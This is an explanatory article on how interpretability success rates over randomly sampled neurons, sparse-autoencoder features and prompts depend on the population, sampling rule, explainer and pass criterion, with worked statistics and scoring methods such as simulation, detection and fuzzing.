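# How often interpretability methods explain a randomly chosen target

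## What a success rate over random targets measures

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained neural network, while most other testing looks only at inputs and outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanistic branch of this research as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. A researcher takes some part of a network, proposes an explanation of it in words or as a diagram, and checks the explanation against data. Papers usually show the parts for which this worked best. A success rate over random targets measures how often a method yields an explanation that meets a stated standard when the target, the thing to be explained, is chosen at random. A target can be a neuron, a feature, a prompt together with the model's response, or a single activation vector.

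### Neurons, features and attribution graphs

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. Most current models are transformers. Their attention layers move information between token positions, and their MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers use many neurons to process the information at each position. A neuron computes one number for each token, called its activation, and researchers say the neuron fires where that number is high. An activation vector lists all the activations at one layer for one token.

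Base64 encodes binary data, such as an image attached to an email, using a set of 64 printable characters, and the result looks like a long run of random letters and digits. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a neuron in a small, one-layer language model that appeared to fire precisely on such text. Because the model had only one layer, the researchers could also read off the neuron's effect on the output directly. It raised the probability of tokens that look like pieces of mixed-case strings and lowered the probability of common English words. The explanation "fires on base64 text" therefore fits both what activates the neuron and how the neuron affects the output.

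Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in another one-layer model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One proposed cause is superposition. In this account, the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts.

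If that is right, single neurons are often the wrong thing to explain, and this is the reason for the sparse autoencoder. It is a small network trained to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, each f measures how strongly that direction is present on the current token, and b is a constant offset. Each learned direction is called a feature, and its f value is the feature's activation. The full set of features is often called a dictionary. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and activation, so nearly all the f values are zero on any one token.

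Bricken and colleagues trained such an autoencoder on a layer of 512 neurons and obtained 4,096 features, one of which was quite specific to base64. The neuron most correlated with that feature had a correlation of only 0.18, and it responded to code, HTML labels and parts of URLs as well as base64 strings. Someone who looked only at neurons would not have found a unit specific to base64 in this model.

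The number of features to explain in a network, however, depends on the size of the dictionary that somebody chose to train. When the same researchers trained a dictionary of 512 features, they found one for base64. A dictionary of 4,096 had three: one responded more to letters within base64 strings, one responded more to digits, and one responded to strings that decode into ordinary text. A dictionary of 16,384 had many more. Neurons and features can still be scored in one framework. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) calls both "units", where a unit can be any function that assigns a single number to an input of the network.

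An explanation may also concern a whole prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by Anthropic, using a transcoder. This relative of the sparse autoencoder learns to imitate what the MLP layers compute, and replacing the neurons with its features gives a replacement model. For one prompt, the researchers then draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active features and whose edges show which features influenced which others and the output. Error nodes represent what the features failed to capture, and nobody can interpret them. The raw graph is large, so the researchers prune the weak nodes and group features of related meaning by hand.

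Their introductory example is a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which the model completes with "Austin". The graph shows features for Dallas promoting features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features in their place, and the model answered "Sacramento". For a prompt that ends partway through a base64 string, a graph might lead from features for the preceding characters, through a base64 feature, to a group of features that promote more mixed-case tokens.

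Barez and colleagues survey several techniques that decode a model's internal representations into natural language. The target of such a technique can be a single activation vector, taken at one place in one text, rather than a unit or a prompt.

### Existence claims and prevalence claims

"Some units have a clear meaning" is an existence claim, so one well-checked case proves it, no matter how the researcher found that case. This claim once needed proof. Elhage and colleagues recall that an earlier team wrote two papers, with seven lines of evidence, about a handful of curve-detecting neurons in a vision model to establish that at least some neurons are interpretable.

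"Most units have a clear meaning" is a claim about prevalence, the share of units that have a clear meaning. Hand-picked examples establish a minimum for that share but provide little evidence of how far above the minimum it is. For example, five well-explained features from a dictionary of 4,096 show that the share is at least 0.12%. Suppose a researcher searches 1,000 features, drawn at random from a very large dictionary, for five with a clear meaning. The search is almost certain to succeed if half of all features have a clear meaning, and it still succeeds about 97% of the time if only one in a hundred does. A reader who sees only the five examples therefore has almost no evidence about which case is true.

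Picked examples also differ systematically from the rest. Bricken and colleagues chose their case studies, which included base64, Arabic script, Hebrew and DNA sequences, because a simple program can recognise such text and so provide an independent check. This favours clearly defined concepts, and they point out that a feature for text about fantasy games would be much harder to test this way.

Luck also affects which examples researchers show when they choose them by score. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same features repeatedly with different random draws of example texts. For three of their four scoring methods, the ten best features from two draws overlapped about as much as chance would predict, or less. A feature shown because it ranked highest probably owes part of its rank to the draw and will likely score lower on the next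 one.

Bricken and colleagues call their case studies "cherry-picked" and "an existence proof", and they analyse the typical feature separately. Lindsey and colleagues write that their cases are "undoubtedly a biased sample". It is a mistake to treat such successes as representative of the whole network. Random sampling avoids this problem because no one's judgement of what looks promising affects which targets are counted. If every target has the same chance of selection, the share of successes in the sample estimates the share in the whole set.

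### The four choices behind a rate

A success rate is the number of sampled targets whose explanation passes divided by the number of targets sampled. It has a definite meaning only for a given population, sampling rule, method of producing explanations, and success criterion.

The population is the full set of targets that the rate describes. Bricken and colleagues had 4,096 features in their main dictionary. They excluded 168 dead features, which fired on none of 100 million examples, and another 292 that fired on fewer than one example in a million, so their results apply to the remaining 3,636.

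The simplest way to sample targets is to give every feature an equal chance of selection. The success rate then estimates the share of all features that a method explains. Another way is to pick a random token and then a feature that fires on it. This selects common features often and the base64 feature hardly ever, so the success rate estimates a share weighted toward common features.

Explanations can come from people or from other models, and the effort put into them varies. In the study by Elhage and colleagues, the raters were some of the paper's authors, and they spent one to two minutes per neuron looking at about 20 snippets of text. In OpenAI's *language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 explained neurons in the much smaller GPT-2. Scores rose when GPT-4 revised its explanations using counterexamples, and more capable explainer models scored higher on average.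 An explanation may therefore fail because the explainer was not capable enough or did not put in enough effort. It may also fail because it had to be short, since some neurons could behave in ways that no brief sentence captures.

A success rate depends on what counts as a pass. Elhage and colleagues told their raters to mark a neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest firings. Even with this rule, two raters marked roughly 40% of an ordinary transformer's neurons as interpretable and the third marked roughly 20%, apparently because the third was less willing to ignore small activations. The researchers later became more pessimistic about the measure, because a neuron can look interpretable at its strongest firings but be polysemantic at weaker ones. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability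 in NLP*, similarly consider the evidence for a label weak if it consists only of selected activating examples. They rate a description more highly if it predicts activation on unseen examples, including ones where the feature should not activate.

A hypothetical example shows how much these choices can change a success rate. Suppose an autoencoder has learned 1,000 features from one layer of a network, and 200 of them are dead. A language model writes an explanation for each of the 800 live features. A second model, given only the explanation, predicts the feature's activation on new tokens. The simulation score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. With a pass mark of 0.5, 480 features pass. Each later row of the table changes one choice from this starting point and keeps the network and autoencoder the same.

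| Choice that changes | Setting | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | Live features, equal chances, first explainer, pass mark 0.5 | 480 of 800, or 60% |
| Population | All 1,000 features, with dead ones as failures | 480 of 1,000, or 48% |
| Sampling rule | Chances in proportion to how often a feature fires | 50% |
| Explanations | A more capable explainer | 560 of 800, or 70% |
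| Criterion | Pass mark 0.8 | 240 of 800, or 30% |

The 50% in the third row depends on an assumption about which features fire often. Suppose the 200 live features that fire most often account for half of all firings, and that 30% of these features pass, compared with 70% of the other 600. The total is still 480 passes (60 plus 420). But if we draw features in proportion to how often they fire, half the draws come from each group. If, within each group, frequency doesn't affect whether a feature passes, the expected success rate is 50%, halfway between 30% and 70%.

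One of the 800 might be a base64 feature that activates on letters but rarely on digits. If the explanation is "base64 text", the predicting model will predict activation on digits too, and the score might be 0.7. The feature then passes at a threshold of 0.5 but fails at 0.8. If the more capable explainer writes "letters inside base64 strings", the score might rise to 0.85, and the feature passes at both thresholds.

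Measurements on real networks show the same sensitivity. Van der Ben and colleagues varied the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the explainer model, the phrasing of the explanations and the autoencoder's design. On both language models and for all four scoring methods, the four procedural choices together accounted for more of the variance in scores than the autoencoder's design did. For simulation scores on the smaller model, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the design for less than 7%. Averages over many features varied less than the scores of individual features. Across four corpora, the mean score for telling activating texts from others stayed between 0.655 and 0.688. The mean simulation score, though, ranged from 0.567 to 0.705, enough to move many features across a pass mark of 0.6.

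Comparisons between success rates are more reliable than the absolute rates, provided that both rates come from the same procedure. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) compares 100 randomly chosen features with 100 randomly chosen neurons from a large commercial model, using one model to explain and test both sets, and reports that the features were significantly more interpretable on average. The three raters in Elhage and colleagues' study also agreed on which of two networks had more interpretable neurons. All three put the redesigned network at about 60%, but they disagreed on whether the ordinary transformer was 20 or 40 points lower.

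Published success rates vary widely between kinds of target. OpenAI obtained explanations that scored at least 0.8 for just over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons, or roughly one in 300. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, judged between 60% and 97% of randomly sampled features interpretable, depending on the model and layer. Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. These rates don't show which kind of target is easiest to explain, because the studies chose targets and judged success differently. OpenAI scored explanations for every neuron in the model automatically, and the 0.8 threshold is high. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues relied on human judgement of 30 features per layer and excluded dead features. Lindsey and colleagues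 don't specify what population their prompts came from or how they sampled them, and their criterion for success was their own satisfaction.

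## Choosing the targets: population, sampling rule and sample size

Researchers usually exclude some of the targets in a network or dictionary before sampling, so the success rate describes only the targets they kept.

### What researchers remove before they sample

Bricken and colleagues excluded dead and extremely rare features from their dictionary of 4,096, which left 3,636. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of these have a good explanation. That makes about 2,909 features, or 71% of the whole dictionary if every excluded feature counts as a failure. Applying the 80% to the whole dictionary would then overestimate the share explained by nine percentage points.

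Dead features can be left out because there is nothing to explain. Excluding very rare features is harder to justify. Bricken and colleagues report, from informal inspection, that almost none of the features in the ultra-rare group were interpretable, while almost all of the more frequent ones were. They suspect the ultra-rare group is an artefact of how the autoencoder trains. But in larger dictionaries they also kept finding rarer features that did not look like artefacts, and in some runs the two groups overlapped in frequency, so they needed two further statistics to separate them. A cut-off based on frequency alone could therefore remove a feature that represents a rare concept. Removing a group because its members look uninterpretable also automatically raises the success rate.

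The excluded share can be much larger than in this dictionary. In a replication that Bricken and colleagues published alongside their paper, Neel Nanda found no dead features, but more than half of his features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these detected the same direction, which he could not interpret. If 80% of his other features had good explanations, the rate for his whole dictionary would be below 40%.

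Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, used one recipe to train sparse autoencoders on ten language models, and the share of live features varied greatly. On GPT-2, 2,962 of 3,072 features were alive, compared with 5,098 of 14,336 on the larger Qwen-2.5-7B. A method that explained 80% of live features would therefore explain 77% of the GPT-2 dictionary but only 28% of the Qwen one.

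Whether a feature counts as dead also depends on how much text the researchers run through the model. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, checked the quality of their autoencoders by counting the features that fired at least once in a batch of 512 tokens. Between 12% and 45% did, depending on the part of the network. A feature that fires on one token in 10,000 has a 5% chance of appearing in such a batch, so many of the features that didn't fire may have been rare rather than dead. On 100 million tokens, the same feature would fire about 10,000 times.

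Some studies filter for much more than frequency. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of features from image models, using dictionaries of 16,384 features. They removed dead features, nearly dead ones and "dense" ones that fire very often, then those with more than 20% of their activation on the background of images. Each remaining feature also needed five pairs of images. The two images in a pair had to have very similar representations in the image model, but the feature's activation on one had to be less than 15% of its activation on the other. The researchers drew 1,000 features at random from those that passed. A language model then used each explanation to predict which image in a pair activated the feature more.

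The resulting accuracy applies to features that respond to foreground objects and whose activations differ sharply between similar images. It is hard to tell what share of the dictionary these features make up. Dead, nearly dead and dense features made up only 2% to 6% of each dictionary by the thresholds in the paper's appendix, but the main text defines a dense feature as one that fires on more than 0.1% of images. About 32 features are active on each image patch, so the average feature fires on roughly 0.2% of patches and would exceed that limit. This doesn't undermine the study's main comparison, because Gu and colleagues tested every form of explanation on the same 1,000 features.

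The most consequential filter uses the outcome itself. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to describe a feature whose direction they had inserted into the model's own activations. They needed existing explanations as training data, and first inspected 200 randomly chosen features from one layer of Gemma 3 27B by hand. For 155 (77.5%), the texts that activated the feature most strongly had no coherent pattern. The existing explanation was accurate for 23 of the other 45, so only 11.5% of the sample had both a coherent pattern and an accurate explanation.

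Meng and colleagues responded by having another language model filter the features, and they built their test sets only from features that passed. On features from the same layer, the trained model's descriptions agreed with the existing explanations about 40% of the time. The researchers describe agreement as a proxy for quality, and this is a reasonable test of whether the model can reproduce good explanations. But it is only weak evidence of how often the model can explain a random feature. If roughly 11.5% of features pass the filter and all others count as failures, the success rate across the whole dictionary is about 5%. That figure may be too low, since the model might also explain some features whose existing explanations are wrong.

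Researchers who report a success rate should therefore state how many targets were in the original population, how many each filter removed, and how many remained. Readers can then convert the rate to whichever population interests them.

### Uniform and stratified samples

In a uniform sample, every target has an equal chance of being chosen. Taking the first few hundred entries of a dictionary instead can bias the results, because their order may not be arbitrary. The dictionaries that Meng and colleagues studied come from a training method that gives priority to low-numbered features. For one layer, the trained model agreed with the existing explanation for 80.5% of low-numbered features and 56.1% of features drawn from the whole dictionary, although both sets had passed the same strict filter. In a smaller dictionary for the same layer, the difference was reversed, at 56.5% and 65.9%,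 so a researcher could not have corrected for the bias by guessing its direction.

In a stratified sample, the researcher divides the population into groups, called strata, and draws a set number of targets from each. The overall rate is then a weighted average:

overall rate = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + W₃p₃ + …

Each p is the success rate in one stratum, and each W is that stratum's share of the population. Suppose a researcher divides the 3,928 live features in Bricken and colleagues' dictionary by firing rate and draws 50 of the 3,636 ordinary ones and 10 of the 292 ultra-rare ones. If 40 of the 50 pass and none of the 10 do, the raw success rate is 40 of 60, or 67%. That rate overweights the ultra-rare features, which make up a sixth of the sample but only 7% of the population. The weighted estimate is 0.926 × 80% + 0.074 × 0%, or 74%.

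Drawing features in proportion to how often they fire skews the result toward common features. Stratifying by firing rate avoids this because the researcher uses firing rate only to group features before sampling, then weights the results so that each feature counts equally.

Layers are another option for strata, because success rates can differ widely between them. Meng and colleagues trained a separate describing model for each of four layers of Gemma 3 27B, with 12,000 examples each. Agreement on the strictly filtered features was 49.2%, 39.6%, 37.1% and 20.2%, from the earliest layer to the latest, for an unweighted average of 36.5%. A uniform sample of 60 features from all four layers might by chance include 20 from the earliest and 10 from the latest, which would push the estimate up. Drawing 15 from each layer removes this chance variation in the mix of layers. It also gives a rough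 rate for each layer, which matters here because no single figure describes the network well.

### Samples weighted by importance

Some features affect a model's output much more than others, and a researcher may care mainly about those. Marks and colleagues compared such features with random ones in Pythia-70M, a small language model. They judged a unit's importance by estimating how much changing its activation would affect the output in two tasks. The first was subject–verb agreement. For a sentence with a singular subject, they estimated the effect of giving a unit the activation it has on the matching plural sentence. A unit was important if this strongly shifted the model's preference between verb forms such as "is" and "are". In the second task, a classifier inferred a person's profession from a short biography, and they estimated the effect of setting each unit to zero.

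They then asked machine learning researchers from an online community interested in AI safety to rate random units and the 30 most important units for each task. For each unit, the raters saw the tokens that activated it most, the output tokens that changed most when it was removed, and a set of example texts. They wrote a description of the unit and rated its interpretability from 0 to 100.

| Units rated | Mean rating, neurons | Mean rating, features |
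|---|---|---|
| Random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| 30 most important for verb agreement | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| 30 most important for the profession task | 36.0 | 81.5 |

Selecting features by importance raised their mean rating by 9.5 points on one task and 28.7 on the other. Anyone who saw only the mean of 81.5 would greatly overestimate how interpretable the typical feature is. Selection hardly raised the ratings of neurons, so importance alone doesn't make a unit interpretable. The task also mattered a great deal. Marks and colleagues noticed that raters tended to label features by topic and overlook grammatical patterns such as "plural nouns", which may have lowered the ratings for verb agreement.

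The study reports mean ratings but not their spread or the number of random units, so the precision of these differences is uncertain. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, the mean of 30 features would have a 95% margin of error of about 9 points. The 28.7-point difference would then be clear, but the 9.5-point difference could easily be due to chance.

Delisle and Tan found a case in which the most important features were unusually poor ones. In many language models, a few activation values are enormous, and a single direction accounts for most of the variation in the activations (up to 99.9%). An autoencoder has to reconstruct that direction. It can do so with several features that each point partly along it, provided their other components cancel out. Many sets of features can do this equally well, and each training run settles on a different one. Removing one feature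 from the set upsets the cancellation and damages the language model's predictions, so that feature ranks as highly important. Its rank then depends more on which set the autoencoder happened to learn than on the language model itself.

On GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no close match in a second dictionary trained from a different random starting point, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. Delisle and Tan also had language models write and test explanations for the 100 most important features and 100 random live features in each dictionary, on eight models. The test measured how well an explanation separated texts that activate the feature from texts that don't, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the top 100 features of Pythia-1.4B, the mean score was 0.551, barely above chance, with one model explaining and the other scoring, and 0.669 when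 the two swapped roles. When the researchers removed the dominant direction before training the autoencoder, these scores rose to 0.732 and 0.743. Scores for the top 100 also rose clearly on four other models, rose slightly on one and fell on two.

The ranking also depends on how the researcher measures importance. On GPT-2, Delisle and Tan replaced a feature's activations with random draws from all of its values, including zeros. Only 4% of the resulting top 50 features recurred in other dictionaries. When they replaced only the nonzero activations with other nonzero values, 83% recurred. Both are reasonable ways to measure a feature's contribution, but they selected very different features.

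The two studies are compatible, because Marks and colleagues trained their autoencoders with a penalty on the size of the activations, and Delisle and Tan found that the problem disappeared in autoencoders of that type. But together they mean that researchers can't tell whether importance weighting will raise or lower a success rate without also scoring a random sample.

Importance weighting is legitimate when the claim is about importance. In *Interpretable Company Similarity with Sparse Autoencoders*, Molinari, Shao and colleagues (2024) used features from Llama 3.1 8B to group companies by the descriptions in their annual reports. To explain the groups, they needed to explain the features that determined them, so they ranked features by the number of groups in which each one mattered. A language model then used each feature's explanation to predict the feature's activations on new sentences.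 It was right 62% of the time for the average feature and 80% for the top 1%, compared with 51% when given random explanations. The 80% figure is relevant to people using these groups, but a claim about the whole dictionary should use the 62%.

The percentage of features with good explanations can differ widely from the percentage of the effect those features account for. Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 features, and 10 of them account for half of the total effect on some output. The other 990 account for the rest in equal parts. If all 10 of the important features and 40% of the others have good explanations, then 40.6% of features are explained, but they account for 70% of the effect. A researcher who samples features in proportion to their effect can estimate the 70% directly, but must weight each sampled feature by the inverse of its chance of selection to estimate the 40.6%.

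Targets chosen by ranking can still be hand-picked if the researcher's judgement of the results influences the ranking. A researcher could try several tasks and report the one whose features came out best, or choose the importance measure or cut-off after reading the explanations. Even without intending to bias the result, they may pick a task because it seems likely to involve clear concepts. Choosing the task, measure and cut-off in advance prevents choices based on the results, and drawing the task at random from a stated list reduces the bias towards tasks with clear concepts. Readers can see how much the selection changed the result if a uniform sample from the same dictionary is scored in the same way.

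### How much a small sample can show

Samples of 30 to 60 targets are common when people do the rating. Elhage and colleagues used samples of 60 neurons, and Kissane and colleagues audited 30 features per layer. The success rate in a sample this small can differ considerably from the population rate by chance. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method whose ranges would contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples.

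The Wilson interval works well for small samples. If p is the success rate in a sample of n targets, and z is 1.96, the interval is:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The more familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), fails near 0% and 100%. For 30 successes out of 30, it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that every target in the population would certainly pass. The Wilson interval runs from 89% to 100%.

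For 21 successes out of 60 (35%), the Wilson interval runs from 24.2% to 47.6%, so the true rate could plausibly be a quarter or almost a half. For 24 out of 30 (80%), it runs from 62.7% to 90.5%. That is enough to support the claim that most of the features pass, but not to tell whether two thirds pass or nine tenths do. With 350 successes out of 1,000, the interval narrows to between 32% and 38%. The size of the population hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it, so a sample of 60 features gives about as precise an estimate for a dictionary of a million features as for one of 4,096.

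Small samples can establish large differences, but usually not small ones. The intervals for 21 of 60 and 24 of 30 don't overlap, and chance is a very unlikely explanation for a gap of 45 points. But suppose 20 of 60 neurons (33%) pass in one network and 25 of 60 (42%) in another. If the true rate were 37.5% in both networks, two samples of 60 would differ by at least five successes about 40% of the time. An approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 points in favour of the first network to 26 points in favour of the second. A researcher would need about 530 neurons from each network to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of the observed size.

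Comparing two methods on the same targets is more efficient than using separate samples. Suppose the 20 and 25 successes come from two methods applied to the same 60 features, and the second method explains every feature that the first does, plus five more. If the methods were equally good, all five differences would favor the same method about 6% of the time. This is still weak evidence, but it is considerably stronger than the same totals from separate samples.

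These intervals account only for chance variation in which targets were sampled. They don't account for disagreement between raters or a criterion that is too lenient, and a larger sample wouldn't fix either problem.

### Ratings that share a layer or dictionary

The Wilson formula assumes that each rating is independent of the others. Ratings often come in clusters because researchers choose a few layers or dictionaries and then sample many features from each. Features from the same layer tend to be similarly easy or hard to explain, so after 10 features from one layer, an eleventh adds less information about the network than a feature from a new layer would.

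A standard correction replaces the sample size n with a smaller effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of ratings per cluster, and ρ measures how similar ratings within a cluster are, from 0 (no similarity) to 1 (identical ratings). The results for four layers from Meng and colleagues imply a ρ of about 0.06, though this is a rough estimate because it uses only four layers. At that value, 60 features drawn as 10 from each of six layers give about as much information as 39 independent features. The interval for a 35% success rate widens from 24–48% with 60 independent features to 22–51%. If the 60 come from only two layers, they are equivalent to about 22 independent features, and the interval is 19–56%.

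Testing more features from the same few layers adds little evidence about layers in general. By the same formula, 1,000 features from four layers are worth about 63 independent ones. If Meng and colleagues had tested only the earliest of their four layers, where agreement was 49.2% on 1,000 features, the ordinary confidence interval would have been 46% to 52%. The results for all three other layers fall outside it.

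This widening applies when the chosen layers represent others that the researcher didn't test. It isn't needed when the sample covers every layer in the population, because the layers are then strata and weren't selected at random. It also isn't needed when the claim is restricted to the tested layers.

Features from the same dictionary also form a cluster. More than half of the features in Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 dictionaries had no close match in another run, so a sample from one dictionary partly reflects chance in its training. A larger sample can give a precise rate for that dictionary, but measuring how much the rate varies between dictionaries requires training and sampling more of them.

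Several ratings of one target also form a cluster. Bricken and colleagues' annotator scored 412 ranges of activation, but these came from only 162 features and neurons. An interval that treated the 412 ratings as independent would be too narrow.

Researchers can also estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole clusters, which is called the cluster bootstrap. Delisle and Tan did this for the text on which they measured importance, because passages from one article resemble each other. They drew 75 articles with replacement from the original 75, ranked the features again, and repeated this 1,000 times. For Pythia-70M, the share of the top 50 features that recurred in other dictionaries was 47.5%, with a 95% interval from 40.5% to 52.5%. For a success rate from several layers or dictionaries, the researcher would resample those in the same way, but the interval is unreliable with only two or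 three of them.

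## Deciding whether an explanation succeeds

Most procedures for scoring an explanation test how well it predicts when a unit activates. Others test how well it predicts the unit's effect on the model's output.

### Simulating the activations

OpenAI introduced simulation scoring in its study of GPT-2's neurons. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied it to features as follows:

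1. They ran the model on 50,000 fragments of web text, each 64 tokens long. They recorded the feature's activation on every token and rescaled it to a whole number from 0 to 10.
2. They took the 20 fragments with the highest activations and showed five of them, with the activations, to GPT-4, which wrote an explanation.
3. They gave GPT-3.5 the explanation and ten other fragments without their activations. Five were highly activating, and five were random fragments on which the activation varied. GPT-3.5 predicted the activation on each token.
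4. They calculated the correlation between the predicted and real activations over all 640 tokens.

The correlation is:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

Here aᵢ is the real activation on token i, sᵢ is the simulated activation, and ā and s̄ are their averages. A score of 1 means the two rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. If the simulating model predicts the same value for every token, the formula divides by zero, so Bricken and colleagues assign a score of 0.

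Cunningham and colleagues list the explanation scores for the first five features in one dictionary, where the features are in arbitrary order. An explanation about the letter "W" and words beginning with it scored 0.55. One about legal terms and court cases scored 0.19, and a vague one, "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11.

Simulation can detect explanations that are vague or name the wrong tokens, but not errors of scale. A model that predicts 1 wherever the real activation is 10, and 0 wherever it is 0, gets a perfect score. A low score can also result from the simulating model rather than the explanation. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced higher simulation scores on average than the smaller Llama 70B.

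### Detection and fuzzing

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, treats an explanation as a classifier that separates texts where a feature fires from texts where it doesn't. The explanation's recall is the share of real firings that it predicts, and its precision is the share of predicted firings that are real. For a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the explanation "the word stop" has high recall but low precision, because it also predicts firings on every other "stop". The explanation "stop after don't" misses the firings after "won't", so it has high precision but low recall. EleutherAI argues that simulation is biased towards recall, because the simulating model could mark every "stop" and still achieve a high correlation.

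In a detection test, a language model judge receives the explanation and a few texts, and predicts which of the texts activate the feature. For each feature, EleutherAI used 50 texts that activated it and 20 random texts that didn't. To get the 50, it ranked the feature's activations by strength and took five texts from each tenth.

In a fuzzing test, the judge reads texts with some tokens highlighted and decides whether those are the tokens that activate the feature. EleutherAI used 70 activating texts per feature, highlighting the correct tokens in 50 and randomly chosen wrong ones in the other 20.

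A judge that accepted all 70 examples would be right 71% of the time without using the explanation. Researchers therefore often report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of positive examples the judge accepts and the share of negative examples it rejects. A judge that accepts everything gets 50%. This matters in practice because EleutherAI found that its judge was very poor at rejecting wrong highlights.

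Detection and fuzzing miss different errors. Detection shows whether an explanation identifies the right kind of text, but not whether it identifies the right token. Fuzzing can give a high score to an explanation that names the right token but leaves out the necessary context, especially if the token is common. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one test. They estimate that scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each with Llama 70B costs about $590 for detection, $680 for fuzzing and at least $3,600 for simulation.

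They also asked people to rate how well 81 explanations described particular texts, on a scale from 1 to 4. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. With only 81 explanations, fuzzing's advantage could be partly due to chance.

Random texts are a weak test of precision. If a feature activates only on "don't stop", the explanation "the word stop" is too broad, but few random texts contain "stop", so a judge using that explanation would still correctly reject nearly all of them. One remedy is to have a model write new texts from the explanation and then check whether they activate the feature. When EleutherAI tried this on 300 explanations, a significant fraction failed to produce activating texts. But the model might happen to write only sentences with "don't stop", and the broad explanation would pass.

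Near misses are a more direct test. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built a system that writes and repeatedly revises explanations of features. To score an explanation, a language model writes some prompts that should activate the feature and others that are close in meaning but shouldn't. If A is the share of the first group that activates the feature, and B is the share of the second group that doesn't, then:

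input score = 2AB / (A + B)

The input score is the harmonic mean of A and B, an average that is low if either share is low. For "the word stop", A might be 0.6 and B might be 0.9, since the near misses might use words like "halt", and the input score would be 0.72. An explanation needs at least 0.8 on both A and B to pass, so this one would fail.

### Human rating with a rubric

Human raters can notice patterns that nobody thought to test for, but only in the text they are shown. Elhage and colleagues showed their raters texts on which a neuron fired strongly. The raters did not see cases where the same pattern appeared and the neuron stayed inactive, unless such a case happened to be in the same snippet. They could therefore mistake a neuron that fired on only some musical phrases for one that fired on music in general.

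Bricken and colleagues wrote a more detailed rubric in 2023:

| Step | What the rater does | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forms an interpretation from the output tokens that the feature promotes and from texts at all levels of activation | None |
| 2 | Rates confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| 3 | Rates how well the highlighted, strongly activating tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| 4 | Rates how well the promoted output tokens fit it | 0–3 |
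| 5 | If some promoted tokens don't fit, checks whether the size of the effect separates them from those that do | 0–1 |
| 6 | Rates how specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14, although the points appear to add up to 15, because a full score on step 4 means that every promoted token fits and step 5 doesn't apply. The rater was one of the researchers and didn't know whether each unit was a feature or a neuron. He scored separate bands of each unit's activation range against a single interpretation, which can reveal a unit whose meaning is clear only when it fires strongly.

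Unlike simulation, detection and fuzzing, the rubric also covers the unit's output. But because the points are added together, a feature can score 0 for output tokens and still exceed 8 points, the level above which the researchers considered features "quite interpretable". Full marks for confidence and activating tokens, plus 1 for specificity, would give it a total of 9. The rater also forms and judges the interpretation using the same evidence, so the rubric doesn't test whether the interpretation predicts anything new.

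### Intervening on the unit

A researcher can test an explanation by changing a unit's activation and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. One way is ablation, which sets the activation to zero. When Cunningham and colleagues removed a feature that fires on apostrophes, the model mainly became less likely to predict "s" next, as in "let's". Another way is to hold the activation at a high value while the model writes. Bricken and colleagues report that text written this way matched their interpretations.

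Paulo and colleagues turned this idea into a score. For each of a set of prompts, the model writes one continuation with the intervention and one without it. A second model then calculates how probable the explanation is, given each continuation:

intervention score = average of [log P(explanation | text with intervention) − log P(explanation | text without it)]

With natural logarithms, a score of 0.69 means the intervention typically doubles the explanation's probability. A strong enough intervention can make a model repeat one word endlessly, which is very easy to explain. Scores are therefore comparable only between interventions of equal strength. The researchers define strength as how much the intervention changes the model's predicted probabilities.

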